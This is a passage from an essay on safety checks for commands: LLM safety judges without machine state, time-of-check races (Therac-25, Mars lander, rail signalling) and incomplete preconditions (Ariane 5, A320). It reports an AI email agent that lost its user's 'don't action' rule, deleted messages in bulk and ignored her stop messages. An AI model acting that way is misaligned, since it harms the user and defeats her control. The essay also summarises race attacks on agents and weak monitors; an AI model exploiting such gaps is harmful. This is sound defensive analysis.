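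The proof that the words alone cannot settle the matter takes only a few lines. Let σ(c, s) be the correct answer for command c in machine state s, and suppose there are two states for which it differs:

σ(c, s₁) ≠ σ(c, s₂)

A judge that receives only the text is a function f(c). Its input is the same in both states, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. Guessing does not increase the expected number of correct answers. If the judge gives the right answer for s₁ with probability q, it gives the right answer for s₂ with probability 1 − q, so the expected number is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2 for any q. With independent guesses, the chance of getting both right is q(1 − q), which is never more than a quarter.

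This argument also applies outside text and language models. Just after the first touch at Warsaw, the A320's gate had readings of one compressed shock absorber, one extended one, and wheels that were not up to speed. An aircraft that had brushed the runway with one wheel and was still flying could have produced the same readings. No rule based on those readings could have been right in both cases, so the fix was to use another reading, such as one from the nose gear. By contrast, the Boeing's right altimeter provided readings that distinguished 2,000 feet from touchdown, but the autothrottle did not use them.

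Taukoor and colleagues tested the argument with 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a machine with a safety door. Each pair had one command and two machine states that called for opposite answers, and in 12 of the pairs the states differed in a single value. A model got credit for a pair only if it got both answers right. The researchers first gave the models the command alone, then added the machine's safety rules, and finally its state. They asked each question five times and took the most frequent answer.

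| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The three successes without state came from models that answered inconsistently when asked again, as one would expect if they had succeeded by luck. When the researchers swapped the two states within each pair, Mistral Small reversed its answers correctly in 14 pairs and Qwen in 11, so these models were responding to the values, not just to the extra text. Llama denied 94 percent of the requests even though it had the information it needed.

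Ordinary accuracy would have hidden most of this. Of the 50 cases in the full test, 33 were unsafe. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied everything and scored 66 percent, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and scored 34 percent. Neither could tell a safe case from an unsafe one, although Mistral Small looks like a much better safety check by this measure. If most of the cases had been safe, Mistral 7B would have scored higher.

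Some commands can be judged from their text and the rules alone. When a command asked for a value outside the machine's permitted range, giving Mistral 7B the rules raised its denials from 8 of 35 to 32 of 35. Filters that look for harmful wording do badly on commands whose safety depends on the machine's state. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of 28 such commands. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers had classed as harmless.

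The scores deserve little weight. The test is small, and its authors wrote the commands, chose the states and made up the rules for two of the three systems; only the filling station's rules came from a real controller. A plain program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right, but the same rules defined the right answers. The four models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so a current frontier model might well do better if given the state. The proof applies to a frontier model without the state just as it does to Mistral 7B.

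The models' task was also easier than a real gate's. Taukoor and colleagues gave them correct, complete and clearly named state values, did not test noisy, partial or outdated ones, and did not run the commands on a machine. For a working system, they recommend reading the state from a validated source, checking the proposed action against the rules, and making sure nothing changes between the check and the action.

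## Conditions that change between the check and the action

A gate can read a condition correctly and still permit an unsafe action, because the condition may change before the action takes effect. Suppose a bank account holds £100 and two programs each try to pay £80 from it. If both check the balance before either pays, both payments go through and the account ends up £60 overdrawn. Computer scientists call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) race. It is a "race" because the outcome depends on the order of events.

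Testing often misses such faults because they appear only when events happen in a particular order. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Its manufacturer told hospitals more than once that an overdose was impossible.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumors with a beam of electrons. For shallow tumors, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. For deeper ones, the beam struck a target that produced X-rays, and a filter evened out their intensity. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode.

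A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. Its third position had a mirror and an ordinary light, which staff used to line up the patient while the beam was off. The main hazard was a beam at X-ray strength without the filter in its path, so the machine had to check that the turntable matched the beam settings.

An older model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found that AECL left much of this protection to software in the Therac-25. A single programmer had written the software over several years, reusing parts from earlier models. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. AECL estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

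A typical single treatment is about 200 rads. The estimates below are rough, because the dose varied enormously when different clinics simulated the faults.

| Place and date | Estimated dose, in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Patient lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; patient died of cancer that November |
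| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer, which surgeons repaired |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Patient died five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Up to 25,000 | Patient died three weeks later |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Patient died in April |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a measurement failure in one of the three small switches that detect the turntable's position, so it improved the switches and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient at Yakima developed strange burns three months later, staff there ruled out an overdose partly because of that claim. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, in which case improving the switches did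 not fix the cause.

### The edit that went unseen

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready, so she turned it on.

The machine stopped almost at once with the message "Malfunction 54", and its display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. The patient had felt a burning shock and was getting up from the table, but the operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did after the machine's frequent harmless stops, and a second burst hit him as he was getting up.

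AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing. Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction, and another patient received a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The fault occurred only if she made the correction quickly, and AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained this.

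The Therac-25's software ran several tasks in turn, and they communicated through shared memory. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the fault from AECL's description:

1. When the cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, the keyboard task set a flag meaning that data entry was complete. The flag recorded that the cursor had been there. It did not record whether the cursor was still there.
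2. The keyboard task also stored the chosen mode and energy in a shared variable of two bytes. The data-entry task used one byte to look up the beam settings. A different task used the other byte to position the turntable.
3. The data-entry task loaded the settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds. During this time a delay routine ran several times. It looked for edits only while a second flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run. It therefore ignored any edit made during the later runs.
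4. Within those 8 seconds, the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. The screen and the shared variable now had the right mode, and the turntable moved to the position for electrons. The beam settings were still those for X-rays.
5. Once the magnets were ready, the data-entry task found the completion flag set and let the treatment go ahead. No part of the program compared the beam settings with the turntable.

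The beam settings matched the prescription when the program read it, but the prescription then changed. The program relied on the assumption that nobody would finish an edit within 8 seconds. New operators probably typed too slowly to violate this assumption, then began violating it as they got faster. The Tyler center had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident.

As a first remedy, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over the switch underneath. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. AECL then changed the software to keep the second flag set until all the magnets were in place, and added a variable to show whether the cursor had left the command line.

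### The counter that rolled over

The overdose at Yakima in January 1987 had a different cause. The operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient, then gave the "set" command that should have moved it back for treatment.

While the machine waited, a setup routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a shared variable called Class3 on each pass. A second task read Class3 and skipped the turntable check if the value was zero. Otherwise, it checked the turntable's position and raised a fault if the position was wrong.

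Class3 was a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the command when it was zero, so the software skipped the check and turned on the full beam, with the mirror in its path, on a patient who should have received 86 rads in total.

This program rechecked the condition many times, but whether it did so on a given pass depended on a variable, Class3, that itself changed. If a command is equally likely to fall on any pass, it has a 1 in 256 chance of arriving when Class3 is zero and the check is skipped. A tester who tried the procedure 100 times would have a (255/256)¹⁰⁰, or about 68 percent, chance of seeing nothing wrong. AECL repaired the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding one.

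### The same bug on the Therac-20

The Therac-20 also contained the Tyler bug, but nobody had noticed. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center in Chicago, had seen that whenever a new class of students started, the center's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week, and then not again for months. After hearing about Tyler, Borger found that the students were editing the settings in unusual ways that triggered the same software error. When that happened, the Therac-20's separate circuits kept the beam from turning on.

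Those circuits protected patients because they monitored the beam equipment directly and did not rely on the software's variables. They also hid the bug. The machine's years without an overdose were evidence that the software and circuits were safe together, but AECL reused some of the software without the circuits.

After the second Yakima accident, the FDA concluded that software alone could not make the Therac-25 safe. AECL added a circuit that shut the beam off after a single pulse of excessive radiation, a separate sensor for the turntable's position, and a hardware interlock on the turntable. Leveson and Turner report that a consultant had recommended an independent position sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses.

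### A stored signal on the way to Mars

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably because its software acted on an old signal. The lander was designed to descend by parachute and then with rocket engines, which had to shut down at touchdown. A magnetic sensor on each of its three legs was meant to detect this, and the software accepted a signal if it lasted for two consecutive readings.

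The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and this movement could briefly trip the touchdown sensors. The designers wanted the software to ignore any signal from before the lander had descended to 40 m. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, found that the software did not act on an early signal but kept it in memory. At 40 m, the software would have treated the stored signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines.

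The lander was then moving at about 13 m per second. Falling the last 40 m in Martian gravity, about 3.7 m/s², would have brought it to the ground at:

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 m per second

The planned landing speed was 2.4 m per second. The sensor's error would have lasted only a moment had the software not stored it.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board inferred all this from ground tests. It classed 7 of 33 possible failures as plausible and called this one the most probable, with "little doubt". Some evidence came from leg tests on a similar lander that NASA was preparing for 2001. According to Spaceflight Now, the sensors tripped in four out of five of those tests.

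Lockheed Martin, the contractor, had tested the legs before launch, but the sensors were wired incorrectly and gave no signal. It corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that engineers knew the sensors produced brief false signals, but neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for checking that the software could handle them.

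### Losing the rules

The rules a gate applies must also persist. On the Cambrian lines in Wales, a signalling computer sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed by radio, and onboard equipment supervises the speed. In October 2017 the computer was meant to be sending seven temporary speed restrictions, all near level crossings, where people needed more time to see a train coming.

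*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains how the restrictions disappeared. Late on 19 October, a train requested a piece of track that it had already given up and that the computer had since allocated to another train. The computer restarted, as it was designed to do when such a conflict arose. These restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year.

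The computer kept permanent speed limits in memory that survives a restart, but temporary ones in memory that does not. After a restart, a second computer should have sent it a fresh copy of the temporary limits, but a fault, probably a corrupted database, had stopped the part of the second computer's program that did this.

The designers required signallers to compare the restrictions on a screen with a printed list before letting trains run again. But the part of the program that had failed was also supposed to update the screen, so the screen still showed the restrictions from before the restart, marked in green as active. The button for resuming service, which should have stayed disabled if anything was missing, also became available. The signallers' list matched the screen, so they resumed service.

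Four trains ran along the coast the next morning without the speed restrictions. Nobody was hurt, but the fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported that the cab display was wrong.

The signalling computer had to meet SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level, but the computer that stored the copy met only SIL 2. The signallers' check was supposed to compensate for the lower level, but RAIB found that it could not, because one failure removed both the restrictions and the evidence that they were missing. Engineers on a French high-speed line with similar equipment had moved temporary restrictions into permanent memory. The supplier did not think this necessary in Wales, because the signallers would check the screen.

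In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw lost a rule in a comparable way. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had connected it to her email. She had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to" (her account, reproduced in Willison, 2026). Goldman (2026) reports that the setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

Yue's real inbox was much larger, and she says this triggered *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the program around the model replaces earlier parts with a shorter summary. Yue says compaction lost her instruction. The agent began deleting messages in bulk and kept going while she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop. She had to run to the computer that hosted it.

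Accounts differ on the damage. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. The cause is also uncertain, because it rests on Yue's diagnosis. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, might have missed one, and had not yet worked that part out.

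If Yue is right about compaction, the test inbox could not have revealed the problem, because it never filled the model's context. Her instruction existed only as text in a conversation that the program could shorten. A delete tool that stayed locked until she pressed a button would have kept the rule outside the conversation, where compaction could not remove it.

### Holding the condition still

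One remedy is to prevent the condition from changing until the action is over. Basic railway interlocking locks the points only while the signal is clear. The signal returns to danger once a train passes it, so without a further lock the signaller could move the points under the train. *Route locking* holds the points until detectors on the track show the train has cleared them. On a long route, the locks release one section at a time behind the train. If a signaller cancels a route while a train is approaching, another lock holds the points until the train has had time to stop.

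Locks can cause false blocks. If a detector wrongly shows that a train is still there, the points stay locked and other trains have to wait. A lock also works only on things the designer can hold in place, which include points and computer files but not a crosswind.

If the condition is stored in a computer, the program can often check it and act in one indivisible step. In the bank example, each program would instruct the database to subtract £80 only if the balance was at least £80. The database would prevent any other change to the balance during that operation, so the first payment would succeed and the second would fail.

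The Therac-25 had no such protection for its shared variables. Leveson and Turner note that it tested and set a variable in separate operations, so another task could run in between. Making these operations indivisible would not have been enough to prevent the Tyler accidents, because setting the magnets took 8 seconds and could not be done in a single computer step. The program would also have had to lock the keyboard during that time, or compare the beam settings with the turntable's position just before turning on the beam.

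Approvals can also expire. Suppose an agent asks to delete a shared folder of old files, and its user approves. Colleagues save something new in the folder at random times, on average once every 10 hours. The chance that the folder has changed t hours after the approval is:

1 − e^(−t/10)

The chance that the folder has changed since the user approved the deletion is about 1.7 percent after 10 minutes and 55 percent after 8 hours. An approval that lapses after 10 minutes therefore removes most of the risk, but without detecting any change. A stricter gate would record the folder's exact contents at approval and refuse the deletion if they were different just before it began.

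*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent a time-limited permission for one part of a task and withdraws it as soon as that part is finished. This deals with "lingering authority", where an agent can still use a permission after the reason for granting it no longer applies.

The last remedy is to check again at the moment of use. If the Mars lander's software had discarded its stored touchdown signal at 40 m and read the sensors again, the false signal would have had no effect, because the legs had finished unfolding by then. Designers still have to consider how much could change between that check and the action.

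### Races in AI agents

An AI agent leaves a gap of a second or more between tool calls because the model has to read one result before it writes the next request. An agent might find a free hour on a calendar and book it just after someone else has taken it. An attacker could also use the gap to swap a file that the agent has already inspected.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of these races in AI agents. Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test set that covers banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They removed tasks about a different kind of attack and tasks with only one tool call. They checked the remaining 66 by hand and found 56 in which one call read something and a later call relied on it not having changed.

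The first of Lilienthal and Hong's three defenses rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, this lowered the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. They suggest the drop was small because the requests were so explicit that, even after rewording, the model had few other ways to do the job.

Lilienthal and Hong's second defense is a monitor that follows the agent's calls and halts before the second call of any pair flagged as risky. To flag the pairs, GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and labeled each ordered pair that could form a vulnerable check and use. The monitor caught 25 percent of the vulnerable cases when given the test set's own sequences of calls, but only 14 percent when the agent made its own plans. Its scores for separating vulnerable from harmless sequences were 0.62 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and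 1 is perfect. The tool descriptions do not show what the user wants or why the agent is making a call, which the researchers could take into account when labeling by hand.

The third defense combines two tools into one, so that the second call follows the first without waiting for the model. With all three defenses, the average gap fell 95 percent, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. If changes come at random, the risk falls in about the same proportion. An attacker who can try repeatedly may still succeed, because 0.08 seconds is a long time for a computer. Only the service that holds the data, such as the calendar's server, can make the check and the booking indivisible. Combining the tools also means the model can't consider the first result before the second call, so this defense suits only decisions that a programmer can write down in advance.

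Together, the defenses cut the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12 to 8 percent, a difference of about three runs in a set of 66 tasks. It is unclear why only 12 percent of runs counted as vulnerable when hand labeling had found a problem in 55 of 66 plans. If the monitor did the counting, the figure may be low partly because the monitor missed cases. The study used a model that is old by late 2026, but a better model would not remove the gap between the check and the action, because the calendar can still change while the model is working.

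Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of agents' actions and found only one other that dealt mainly with this race. That later paper covered ten open-source agents that operate web browsers and found the race common and exploitable on many real websites, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

Rashidi also describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When someone opened an unfamiliar project, the program displayed a prompt to confirm that they trusted it, but versions before 1.0.111 could run the project's code before the user answered.

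Rashidi sees a wider pattern of authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever". Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting to outside services. An agent's software may examine a tool's description when it first connects and rely on it for every later call, although the tool's owner can change what the tool does. Users may likewise approve a plug-in once, and the approval lasts indefinitely. The gap between check and use can last for months, so a faster agent would hardly shorten it. The software would have to recheck the tool or plug-in whenever it changed.

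## Conditions the designers left out, and equipment put to new uses

A gate with accurate, up-to-date readings can still permit an unsafe action if its list of conditions leaves something out. The hot-water tank split because nobody had required its vent to be open. A designer could add the vent to the list, but other conditions may be missing too, and for most everyday actions the list is never complete.

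### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, wanted a program to choose its actions by deducing from written facts that they would work. *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more conditions soon makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another condition. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

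A standard example is a driver who starts a car without checking for a potato in the tailpipe. Thielscher points out in *The Qualification Problem* that checking would not be enough, because someone could put a potato there while the driver walked round to the door. Each extra condition also has to remain true until the driver acts.

People act anyway, by assuming that nothing unusual is wrong. McCarthy's method, *circumscription*, turns this habit into a formal rule: the only things that prevent an action are those whose existence follows from the known facts. For a robot that stacks blocks, the rule might read:

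block A can go onto block B ⇔ A is clear, B is clear, and nothing is abnormal

The last condition covers every obstacle that nobody listed, and the program treats it as true unless there is evidence against it. If new information shows that A is glued to the table, the program withdraws its conclusion. Ordinary logic cannot do this, because a new fact never cancels an old conclusion.

Vladimir Lifschitz published a flaw in this method in 1987. Suppose the robot glues A to the table and then tries to lift it. The sensible prediction contains one abnormality, which is that the block will not move after the gluing. But another prediction is that something was wrong at the start, so the gluing failed and the block stayed free. This also contains one abnormality, so the program has no basis for choosing the first prediction and cannot even conclude that the gluing will work. Thielscher's repair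 is to assume away only abnormalities that have no cause. This rules out the initial fault, which nothing explains, but allows the block to be stuck because the glue caused it.

A gate needs a shorter list of conditions than a planner does, because it only has to prevent harm. It does not need to check that a rowboat has oars, since a boat without them stays at the bank, but it does need to check for leaks, because a leaking boat may sink in midstream. Even this shorter list has no natural end, and a gate with a finite list in effect applies circumscription, treating every unlisted danger as absent. Estimating probabilities does not avoid the difficulty because, as McCarthy notes, people usually do not consider a possibility like a sea monster at all, so they never assign it a probability.

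Engineers can work with an incomplete list of conditions because they restrict the setting. McCarthy compares a real river with the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. By convention, the puzzle contains only what its text mentions or implies, so someone who proposes walking to a bridge has misunderstood it. At a real river, people can only guess that there is no bridge. Shakey, an early robot that planned its own actions, succeeded with toy blocks in a closed environment where nothing unexpected could disturb it. Industry uses fences, fuel standards, staff training and operating procedures in a similar way, and these keep most of the unlisted obstacles away.

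A list of conditions is therefore complete only for a particular setting. A broader setting can make the list incomplete even if nobody has changed the gate.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of software that had worked on Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the official inquiry board's findings.

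The rocket carried two identical units, called inertial reference systems, that measured its orientation and movement. One was active, and the main computer would switch to the other if the active one failed. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

Part of their software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. The calculation assumed that the rocket was standing still in a known position, so its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Arianes, this let controllers halt the countdown in its last seconds and resume it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the new rocket would share software with its predecessor.

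The alignment software calculated a quantity called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted the result from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Nothing checked the conversion's precondition that the number had to fit. On Ariane 4 the number always fit, because the rocket could not gain enough horizontal velocity during those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large about 30 seconds after lift-off.

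The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload to 80 percent of its capacity, reasoning that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone used trajectory data in this analysis. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

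The failure then took less than three seconds:

1. The conversion failed in the backup unit and raised an exception, a signal that the program cannot continue normally. The specification called for the processor to shut down after any exception, so it did.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer had no working unit to switch to.
3. The active unit's last output included diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data.
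4. The main computer swiveled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow and broke up.

Both units were in working order when they shut down. They ran the same software, so for this error the beta factor, described earlier for sensors, was 100 percent. Lions traces the shutdown rule to the Ariane program's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, for which switching to a backup is sensible.

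Tests did not reveal the missing condition either. The supplier had tested the unit under harsher physical conditions than Ariane 5 would impose, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight used software models in place of the two units. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because it considered them already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the trajectory from the flight and reproduced the failure.

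### Would a written precondition have helped?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that the real mistake was reusing software without a precise statement of what it required. They would have put the requirement in the conversion routine, as the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. Meyer had designed Eiffel, a programming language that lets programmers write such conditions and have the computer check them.

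They thought this line might have exposed the error in three ways. Testers could have switched the check on. The check could also have stayed on during the flight, although they thought this unlikely because computing time was short. They expected most from reviewers, who would have compared every use of the routine with its precondition and found that Ariane 5 violated it. Their answer to whether all this would have prevented the loss of the rocket was "probably yes".

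Ken Garlington, who developed flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, disagreed. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, breaks the argument about reviewers into steps, each of which had to succeed:

1. The programmers had to write the precondition, and write it correctly, although they considered an overflow improbable.
2. The reviewers had to understand how the unit would behave in the whole rocket, which was another company's responsibility.
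3. They had to read the code, where senior engineers often prefer documents in plain English.
4. They had to examine this precondition thoroughly, among many others.
5. They had to have Ariane 5's trajectory, which the partners had left out of the specification.

A series of steps can be unlikely to succeed even if each step is likely to. Nobody knows the true figures, but if each step had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all five succeeded would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. For "probably yes" to be right, each step would need a chance of at least about 87 percent.

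Garlington also found errors in the proposed line. It has no lower limit, so a large negative number would pass the check and then fail to convert. In the web version, *Put it in the contract* (1997), the routine also starts from an integer, so the fatal conversion would already have happened. The printed version correctly starts from a floating-point number. Two specialists made these mistakes in a single line even though they had the accident report, which supports Garlington's doubts about the first step.

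The other two routes look no better. Each test lacked either the real units or the real trajectory, so the check would never have received a value that was too large. During the flight, a violated precondition would have raised an exception, and the specified response to any exception was to shut the unit down.

The disagreement is about how people would have reacted to a visible limit. Jézéquel and Meyer assume that somebody would have seen it, asked how large the horizontal bias would get on Ariane 5, and obtained the trajectory to find out. Garlington assumes that the partners would have kept to their decision about the trajectory even with the limit in front of them. The inquiry's findings give some support to both. The engineers had already identified the horizontal bias as a risk, so writing the condition down would have taken little extra insight. Lions also says that declaring the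 unit's operating limits would have helped to identify the conflict, though the declaration belonged in the specification. But several companies had jointly accepted the reasoning for leaving the variables unprotected, and a reviewer might well have accepted it too.

Garlington preferred a test of the complete system. Its great advantage is that nobody has to think of the missing condition beforehand, because the rocket's simulated flight would have produced the excessive value. The test still needs the real unit and the right trajectory. Both remedies thus depend on the same missing trajectory data, which Lions recommended including in both specifications and test requirements. Jézéquel later replied that the paper had been much less ambitious than Garlington thought.

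### An aborted landing at Copenhagen

The thrust reversers of an Airbus A320 would not open on the runway at Warsaw in 1993, and a reverser on another A320 would not close in the air at Copenhagen on 8 April 2022.

Airbus's landing procedure requires pilots to make a full stop once they have selected reverse thrust. The Danish Accident Investigation Board's *Serious incident to CS-TNV* (2024) describes a landing in a gusty crosswind. The captain selected full reverse just as the left wheels touched the runway. Weight then came onto both main landing gears, and the reversers began to open. The aircraft bounced slightly. The captain was unhappy with its attitude and, unaware of having selected reverse, pushed the thrust levers fully forward to take off again (a go-around).

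According to Airbus' *Thrust Reverser Selection is a Decision to Stop*, each engine's control unit checks whether the aircraft is on the ground when the pilot moves the lever out of reverse. If it is, the unit commands the reverser to close and maintains the command until the reverser has closed. If the aircraft is in the air, the unit does not start this sequence.

The right engine's unit received a "ground" signal and the left engine's unit a "flight" signal. Separate chains of computers supply the two units, with slightly different delays, and the two levers may not have moved exactly together. A difference of a fraction of a second would not have mattered in a steady landing, but this one fell within the bounce. When the left unit next received a ground signal, it could command the reverser to close only while the wheels stayed down, and they did not stay down long enough.

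The right engine accelerated to full thrust while a separate protection held the left one at idle. The aircraft, flying at a height of about 10 feet, veered off the left side of the runway and nearly hit obstacles. The crew regained control, shut down the left engine and landed safely with three of that engine's four reverser doors still open.

Investigators tested the reverser's parts and found no relevant fault. The flight recorder stored the lever positions only once a second, not often enough to confirm the exact timing. But tests on a control unit of the same type reproduced the behavior, and the Danish Accident Investigation Board agreed with Airbus that the software's logic was the only likely explanation.

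The designers had considered an aborted landing only with the wheels firmly on the ground. Canadian guidance for certifying aircraft, written after a Boeing 737 crashed at Cranbrook in 1978, describes much the same sequence. The 737's crew had taken off again to avoid a snow sweeper, and a reverser stayed open. The A320's logic can handle that sequence. No authority required manufacturers to consider a bounce, and Airbus's review concluded that the logic could fail only outside its intended use, which the landing procedure defined. The procedure was therefore a context assumption, because the gate's safety depended on pilots following it but the gate could not enforce it.

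Airbus then checked how well pilots followed it, using data from 3.4 million flights by 31 airlines. About one flight in a million included a go-around after the crew selected reverse, or roughly one a month across all A320-family aircraft. The estimate is rough because, at that rate, the sample would contain only three or four cases.

It also makes the aircraft's service record weaker evidence about this particular danger than it seems. A320-family aircraft with this type of engine had made more than 95 million flights, and Airbus knew of no earlier case in which the control unit had failed to command a reverser to close in an aborted landing. But if one flight in a million tests the logic, only about 95 of those flights would have done so, and fewer still would have included a bounce at the critical moment. The European regulator, EASA, counted the long record among its reasons for giving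 Airbus time for a thorough review.

Airbus found that the problem could affect only A320 and A340 aircraft with CFM56 engines. It made the full-stop rule more prominent in the pilots' manual and began developing new engine software. It planned to have the software ready in 2025 for the CFM56-5B, the version on most of the aircraft that will stay in service. It also planned to correct a cockpit display that had not shown guidance on steering with uneven thrust while the reverser was open.

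Reminding pilots of the rule has its limits. Both pilots at Copenhagen knew it, but they were convinced that selecting full forward thrust would close the reversers anyway. The captain had made a similar go-around in 2019, and both reversers had closed at first, although one door later came unlatched. The rule is also hard to follow when two pilots take the two actions within seconds of each other, as happened when another A320 crew began a go-around at Corfu in June 2024, a year after Airbus published its warning. According to the British investigators' summary, AAIB (2025), the co-pilot had selected reverse at touchdown, and the captain took over and applied full power before realizing this. The captain switched between full power and full reverse before stopping about 340 m from the end of the runway.

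### Management of change

Industrial plants try to find such gaps through *management of change*, a formal review before anyone modifies equipment, procedures or operating limits. In the United States, federal rules have required it since 1992 at plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals. The company must write down the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorize it. It must also train the affected staff before start-up.

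For a gate, this means rechecking its safety argument with the new values, as the owners of the hot-water tank should have done before adding a second shower. Lions recommended a similar exercise for Ariane 5's flight software. Engineers were to identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values that equipment supplied, check these assumptions against the stated restrictions on the equipment, and verify the range of each variable. Reviewers from outside the project were to judge the substance of the arguments, not just confirm that the checks had been done.

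A review can help only if somebody notices a change. The US rules exempt a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, from review because checking every new valve of the same model would waste effort. Ariane 5's inertial unit could have counted as a replacement in kind because it met its specification, which did not mention the new trajectory. Almost everything new was in the rest of the rocket. Similarly, a user who approves an AI agent's action for one project and lets the approval stand for the next can miss that the setting has changed.

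At Copenhagen, what pilots did differed from the procedure, but there was no modification to review. Airbus learned how often this happened by searching flight data after the incident. Airlines already have to collect such data for larger aircraft, and the Danish Accident Investigation Board recommends using it to monitor whether crews follow procedures. This monitoring can detect a setting that drifts without anyone deciding to change it.

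Caution about changing software can preserve a fault. Lions presumed that the Ariane project kept the unnecessary alignment function because it thought it unwise to alter software that worked well. Leaving software alone avoids introducing new errors, but it is safe only while the conditions around the software also stay the same. Still, it is reasonable to worry about changes. EASA weighed the risk that modifying the A320's reverser system would create a new danger, and updates sometimes have to be undone. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that an emergency directive in November 2025 required changes to a flight-control computer on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. On the newer ones, the remedy was essentially to reverse a recent software update.

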